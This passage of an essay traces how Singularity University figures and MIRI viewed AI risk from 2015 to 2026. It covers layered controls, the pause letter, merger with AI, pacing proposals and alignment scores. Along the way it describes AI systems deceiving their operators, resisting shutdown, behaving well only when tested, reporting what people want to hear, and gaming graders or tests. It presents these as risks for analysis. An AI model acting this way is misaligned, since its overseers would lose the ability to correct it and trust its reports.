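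Those are the four headings, in the same order, of the research priorities that Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had published in January 2015. Their paper accompanied an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Musk gave $10 million that year.

| Heading | Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's question | Jacobstein's version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system satisfy its formal requirements? | Check the software against its formal specification |
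| Validity | Could it satisfy them and still behave badly? | Test it, since the specification might permit malicious behaviour |
| Security | Can unauthorised people manipulate it? | Stop anyone hacking it "from within or without" |
| Control | Can people correct it once it is running? | Build perhaps a dozen layered, redundant controls |

So at least one senior member of SU's faculty was following technical safety research and passing it on to a general audience. His main addition was the redundancy. If twelve controls each failed independently one time in ten, all twelve would fail together one time in a trillion.

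The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that the layers fail independently. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that something defeats every layer at once, such as a system that deceives the people operating all of them, the overall risk is at least one in a hundred, however many layers there are. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had discussed one reason to expect such failures. A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to prevent that. They wanted research into designs without that incentive. Jacobstein's layers would be much more reliable with such a design than with a capable system that was trying to get past them.

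He found antivirus software encouraging. Viruses and worms are snippets of AI, he said, and defenders use AI to catch them, much as predators and prey compete. Kurzweil had made the same argument in 2005, and it is no stronger here, because defenders have often learned of a new virus only from its first victims.

Jacobstein was wary of early regulation, which he thought was slow and prone to error because lawyers write it. He would accept "thoughtful, considered regulation" for part of the problem, though it was neither his first nor his second choice. But he said that self-regulation would not be enough, and that whoever owns or deploys an AI system should be responsible for what it does, as a company is for its employees. This was more than Kurzweil had proposed. Liability would work well for a faulty medical program, but not for a disaster that bankrupts the company or kills the people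 who would sue.

Jacobstein did not think anyone could put a simple set of moral rules into a machine. He expected AI systems to learn morality by observing people, as children learn it from their parents, so he thought people should set a good example. He acknowledged that even children only tend to take after their parents. Children also share much of their parents' emotional makeup, while a machine might have none of it.

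Faculty members' views differed. Jacobstein complained that people's first association with AI was "Terminator", but Dan Barry, his co-chair in 2012, had cited the film when he warned an executive class about autonomous weapons. Marc Goodman, who had chaired policy, law and ethics, published *Future Crimes* in 2015, a long catalogue of how criminals exploit new technology. Kurzweil found it reassuring that billions of people would have AI, while Jacobstein said that OpenAI, the laboratory Musk had helped to found, brought "some risk, because it distributes powerful AIs all over the world", though he still judged it positive on balance.

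### Dissent and the commercial turn

The sharpest disagreement came from Yampolskiy, the former summer student, whose 2021 paper classified the arguments of people who doubt the danger of AI. One such argument is that there is plenty of time. Kurzweil had made a version of it in *Time*, writing that we had time to devise ethical standards whether human-level AI arrived in 2029 or decades later. Yampolskiy replied that making AI safe might take even longer than building it. This is a particular problem for Kurzweil, because he expected human-level AI sooner than most experts did, which left less time to make it safe.

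Yampolskiy also suspected a conflict of interest among people whose careers depend on AI. That explains little about Kurzweil, who had published much the same views years before Google hired him. Yampolskiy's comparison of AI sceptics with climate change deniers is also strained. He conceded that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker, because nobody can yet test one.

Nikola Danaylov, who runs the Singularity Weblog, made a different complaint in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Danaylov, 2015), a talk to an SU meetup in the Netherlands. He asked why an organisation with this name and chancellor was "not about the singularity". SU gave its students *The Singularity Is Near* but looked at most five to fifteen years ahead. He blamed the business model. SU sold access to leaders who could pay, charged up to half a million dollars for an event by his account, and took a 5 percent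 stake in start-ups, so it had no place for ideas that could not become companies. He reported that Rob Nail, SU's head, telephoned to say that some of his points were good and some bad, but didn't say which.

Danaylov was hostile to SU and gave no source for the fees, but SU's later history supports his account of its general direction. By 2018 it had become a for-profit company with a charter that commits it to social benefit. In February of that year, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that SU had lost Google's funding and laid off 14 people. Nail (2018), in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, replied that Google had only reduced its support for the summer programme, and that SU had decided months earlier to postpone and redesign the programme. He said the staff were laid off because they "no longer had an assignment". On either account, SU's longest course had stopped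 running while its conferences continued. Nail's statement also welcomed new investors and a forthcoming summit in Sydney.

Nail left in November 2019, and SU planned to cut about 60 more jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. By then SU was selling a one-week executive course for $14,500. The summer programme, once free to students, had become a start-up programme that cost $30,000, and the chairman told the faculty that SU would seek more individual and corporate members. An organisation in this position could do little work that customers would not pay for, and executives were unlikely to pay for research into controlling superintelligence. Yet Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI was now ten years away, so it fell for the first time within the three-to-ten-year period that SU's executive programme had promised to cover.

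## The founders' views as AI became powerful, 2023–2026

### Kurzweil and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Kurzweil and Yudkowsky did not. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the signers were asking for too little and that large training runs should stop indefinitely worldwide.

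Kurzweil thought the signers were asking for too much. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023), he objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a test and that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't. He also pointed to AI's benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy, and believed there was a "more tailored way" to address the signers' worries.

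The complaint about vagueness was fair, since OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but the vagueness was easy to fix. In October 2023 an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a number they can calculate. Coordination is a harder problem, but it affects tailored measures too, because a laboratory that spends six months on safety tests falls behind a rival that skips them, just as it would by pausing. Kurzweil's point is therefore a better argument for an agreement that binds everyone than against slowing down.

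A PR Newswire press release (2023) identified Kurzweil as a co-founder and board member of Singularity Group, a name SU's company was using, but presented the letter as his own opinion. SU does not appear to have taken a position on the pause, or on existential risk from AI since then.

### The chapter on peril

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, gives twenty pages to a chapter called "Peril" and eighty-four to one on how life is getting better. Though short, the "Peril" chapter is more technical about AI than his 2005 book, which had offered little beyond the open market and good values.

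Kurzweil now uses the AI safety field's categories of risk, judging by Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of The Singularity Is Nearer*. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as terrorists using AI to design a pandemic. In outer misalignment, the designers give a system a goal that doesn't capture what they wanted, and it does harm by pursuing that goal. In inner misalignment, the goal is right, but the system learns something else in training. For example, a program meant to recognise cancerous cells might learn to look for a mutation that merely accompanied the disease in its training data, and treatment based on its answers would hurt patients.

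This example is mild, because doctors could catch the error by testing the program on new patients. MIRI fears a system that has learned a different goal and is clever enough to behave well whenever anyone tests it.

Kurzweil gets closer to that fear in *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), an essay adapted from the book. He writes that people will be unable to understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions even if it explains them, just as the best human Go player could not fully follow a far stronger program's explanations. He therefore puts some hope in "eliciting latent knowledge", research into making an AI report what it knows rather than what it thinks people want to hear.

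The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, presented this as an unsolved problem in 2021, using the example of an AI guarding a diamond. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone. But if its trainers can judge its answers only by looking through the camera, it can score well either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the same answer in every case the trainers can check, so training may produce either.

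Shortform mentions two more of Kurzweil's hopes. One is "imitative generalisation", in which researchers train an AI to write notes that help people make accurate predictions, then train a model to answer harder questions as people with those notes would. People can see what the answers rest on by reading the notes, at least until the notes become too long or strange to follow. The other is that AI systems will examine one another's reasoning and flag problems for human analysts. That fails if the systems share a flaw, a weakness Jacobstein's layers also had.

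None of these methods is a solution, and Kurzweil does not present them as one, but his position has changed. In 2005 he hoped the question of control would not arise, because AI would share our values once it was part of us. In 2024 he wrote that people should stop "pinning our hopes on the unstable distinction between humans and AI" and concentrate on making the systems safe and aligned. He now treats the market as "one hopeful argument" among several, although customers accepted cigarettes for decades despite the harm they caused. He still writes that AI will be "us", but now mainly because it is emerging from an economy that people built.

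He is also franker about competition, writing that military powers will have strong reasons to race towards superintelligence and may neglect alignment as they do. He praises the principle, agreed at the 2017 Asilomar conference, that countries should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. Yet he also uses the reasoning that starts arms races, asking readers whether they wouldn't want "an even more intelligent capability" on their own side if an enemy sent intelligent war machines against them.

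Kurzweil's main reason for thinking people will manage is that they have so far avoided nuclear war, which most of the adults around him as a child considered almost inevitable. But besides relying on wisdom, governments signed treaties that limited nuclear testing and the spread of the weapons, which is closer to what advocates of slowing AI want than to what Kurzweil wants. He also still sees a nuclear danger, and in the same chapter he worries that hypersonic missiles will lead some government to misjudge the risks of a first strike.

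### Why merger comes too late

Much of Kurzweil's case for safety now rests on alignment, but his book is still subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. How well merging would protect people depends on when it happens relative to advances in AI. According to the jacket of *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI will pass human intelligence by the end of this decade, become superintelligent during the 2030s, and connect directly to our brains by 2045. In the 2024 essay, he repeats his earlier forecast that brain–computer interfaces will start adding to our thinking in the 2030s and do most of it by the end of that decade. Once connected to our brains, AI will be "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor, according to a passage collected in Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*.

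So machines at least as capable as people would exist for anywhere from a few years to sixteen years without any deep merger, which could not protect anyone during that time. For part of that period, the machines would be far more capable than people.

Faster work on brain interfaces would not obviously close the gap, because Kurzweil expects people to build the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*. People should not let such an AI design implants for their brains unless they can trust it, and if they can trust it, they have already solved the alignment problem. Merging with AI may be desirable for other reasons, but on this account people would have to make AI safe first.

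Kurzweil's best reply is probably that progress will be gradual. He writes that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt", and in 2005 he expected a period of consolidation after machines reached human level. Gradual progress would certainly help, but it would protect people just as well if nobody merged with AI.

Brain-computer interfaces have a long way to go. Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024 and had reached twelve people by September 2025. The implant lets someone with paralysis move a cursor by imagining the movement. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, well under half the speed of ordinary conversation. These devices are valuable for people who cannot move or speak, but they carry instructions out of the brain and add nothing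 to its reasoning. Meanwhile, some forecasts for human-level AI have moved earlier. By November 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 looked "so conservative", a view Diamandis reported with approval. If human-level AI arrives early and the interfaces do not, the dangerous period gets longer.

Kurzweil, who advises a brain-interface company called Subsense, was as enthusiastic as ever that month. Asked in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) whether people can and should merge with AI, he said that people had already put language and purpose into a machine, and that the machine "did not come from Mars". He called expanding how we think "the definition of humans". He had used the Mars line in 2017, and it still has the same limitation, since people also made computer viruses and human origin doesn't make a technology safe.

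*Fortune* printed his answer next to an objection from a *Nautilus* article by the philosopher Susan Schneider. She argues that even if microchips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness without ending it, "the person who remains may not even be you" after too many changes. People who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it.

Kurzweil's answer in his book is that our cells constantly renew themselves and we remain the same people, so he expects gradually replacing brain tissue with artificial parts to preserve identity too. This is a decent reply about replacement, where each new part does what the old one did. But Schneider is talking about radical enhancement, where the new parts do something different, and Kurzweil expects them to multiply our intelligence a millionfold. People do survive large changes, such as growing up, and it is hard to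 say where the limit lies. If Schneider is right, though, merger could go exactly as planned and still not save the people who went through it.

The same doubt applies to their values. Kurzweil himself asks where human decision-making will be "when our own thoughts largely use nonbiological systems". If an artificial part does most of a person's thinking, its aims matter as much as those of any separate machine.

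### Diamandis from "the luxury of caution" to pacing

In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit, Diamandis's conference for executives, Musk said there was perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI would end humanity. He thought the likely benefits outweighed this risk, and he compared making such an AI to raising a child of godlike intelligence.

Diamandis emphasized the harm of going without AI. By June 2026, in *The Real Fear Isn't AI* (Diamandis, 2026), he was arguing that "every year we delay, people die from conditions AI could have helped detect." He wrote that the loudest critics of AI lived in places with good hospitals and schools and could wait through another decade of hearings and committees, which he called "the luxury of caution". A mother in Lagos whose child has an undiagnosed heart defect could not. The world will be short of about 11 million health workers by 2030, and 273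 million children and young people are out of school.

The post appeared after several attacks on AI companies, including a petrol bomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Diamandis was right to call that terrorism, but his argument about delay is less convincing, because nearly all his examples are systems that already exist. AI already reads retinal scans. GraphCast, which he praises for producing ten-day weather forecasts in under a minute, is a specialised program that Google DeepMind announced in 2023. These systems would keep running during a pause in training more powerful general models.

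A pause would delay whatever the next models could do that the present ones can't. That could be a great loss if it included a cure for cancer. But Diamandis had not estimated the loss or compared it with any estimate of the risk. Under "existential risk" he listed climate change, pandemics, food and energy, but not AI.

In August 2026, Diamandis turned to public distrust of the industry. "The public is not wrong," he wrote in *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem* (Diamandis, 2026). His preferred remedy came from a follower on X, who wanted companies to deliver visible results in health, housing, education and the cost of living rather than "safety pledges."

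Then the argument inside the industry became public. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Altman and Musk quickly endorsed it, and Hassabis did so more cautiously. Goertzel, a former SU faculty member and adviser, thought the proposal dubious.

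Diamandis adopted Amodei's phrase eleven weeks later. In *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (Diamandis, 2026), published on 30 November, he agreed with Harari that AI was "a problem of pace". He wanted developers to pace progress deliberately "rather than slam on the brakes", and he backed two ways of pacing it.

One is a shared speedometer, proposed a week earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the ones that did come next:

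log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(word i | the words before it)

Log-perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Laboratories would commit not to go below certain values until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. This is much more precise than "more powerful than GPT-4", so it addresses Kurzweil's 2023 complaint. However, scores are comparable only if every laboratory measures them on the same text. Log-perplexity also doesn't capture how much more capable a model can become after this first stage of training, when a laboratory rewards it for completing tasks.

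Musk has proposed a shared check on AI development, in which rival laboratories would test each frontier model before its release. Diamandis points out that competitors have good reason to look for each other's flaws. They also have reasons to exaggerate those flaws, and a test before release comes too late to prevent problems that arise while the developer is using the model internally.

Diamandis also wants each laboratory to publish quarterly figures for the share of its computing power it uses for alignment. He mentions that OpenAI pledged 20 percent to its "superalignment" team in 2023. OpenAI dissolved that team less than a year later, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it had never received the promised share. His demand for regular figures therefore seems sensible, and it is probably the easiest of his proposals to carry out.

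This is a real change from June. Limits that hold back a model also hold back the cures it would have found. Diamandis now accepts this, though he had recently described such losses in terms of dead children. He also no longer treats AI only as a tool, and writes that a superintelligence could have interests of its own and still support humanity's needs. When Harari doubts that people can control something so much cleverer than they are, Diamandis answers "Maybe", and says this is why alignment has to come first.

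Diamandis's view of fear hasn't changed since *Abundance*. He opens the new post with the amygdala, then argues that motorcyclists steer towards whatever they stare at, so a civilisation that stares at dystopias will end up in one. Riders do learn this, but they also learn to look for potholes, so the analogy also supports paying attention to danger. The post calls fear a "pandemic", which is odd because its practical proposals come largely from people who are afraid. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all supported pacing before he did, and their support may have influenced his change of position more than any new argument did.

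### Raising a mind

Diamandis bases his hopes for alignment partly on a comparison with parenthood. In the November post he writes that people are "raising a new form of intelligence" that learns from the information they give it. Jacobstein had also compared AI to a child ten years earlier. Diamandis also borrows the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's image of a mother who is far more intelligent than her infant and wants only the best for it.

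The AI is the child in the first comparison and the mother in the second. A mother's care evolved over millions of years rather than being taught by her baby, and nobody yet knows how to produce such care in a machine.

Modern AI systems learn from more than information. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores the system's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. If a company's grader gives high scores to answers that sound confident, but its users want true answers, training will strengthen a confident answer even when it is false.

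This is a problem for the idea that an AI will learn to care about people by learning from them. A system could read everything people have written about looking after one another and still learn to do whatever its grader rewards. That would matter less if the grader rewarded exactly what people want.

Diamandis says "the objective function for AI is to uplift humanity", which he defines as giving everyone access to food, water, energy, healthcare and education. This definition leaves out much of what makes a life good, since a well-run prison provides most of the things on the list. He plainly wants more for people, since he also hopes they will find and pursue purpose, but a system that aims for a high score would work towards what the score measures.

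His answer to the fear that AI and people will compete for resources has a similar gap. He argues that an AI that wants more energy has every reason to help build fusion plants and solar power in space, which would make life cheaper for everyone. Wanting energy does give an AI a reason to build them, but whether it has a reason to share the power afterwards depends on its goals, which were in question from the start.

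### MIRI and the company grades

MIRI has moved further from both founders' views since 2023. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its scientists' view that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, it will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe". In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states what they consider the default outcome. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement. An interview with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, on the podcast Clearer Thinking covered possible ways to enforce such an agreement, including tracking advanced chips, capping the size of training runs and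 sending inspectors.

MIRI's and Kurzweil's timelines are not far apart. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They disagree about whether people can learn to align such systems while building them. Training produces networks of billions of numbers whose workings nobody fully understands, so in MIRI's view developers can't tell whether a system has the goals they wanted, and they may get no chance to correct the first serious mistake. A reviewer for Lawfare judged the book's central thesis unproven, which seems right, since a strong case that AI is dangerous doesn't establish that extinction is nearly certain. But Kurzweil's "cautiously optimistic" outlook and Diamandis's future of abundance are no better proven, and both depend on alignment working.

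Diamandis wants a standard, independent alignment score for frontier models and complains that there are "only pieces" of one. These include MASK, a test of honesty, and Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models automatically. A single published score would let customers and governments compare models, but laboratories would soon train for it, and a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

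Diamandis also cites the AI Safety Index, which grades companies rather than models. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter that Kurzweil had declined to sign. He reports that in the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came top with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and DeepSeek failed. These overall marks combine many kinds of safety practice, and a company can earn credit for publishing its policies without knowing how to control a superintelligence. In the summer 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety.
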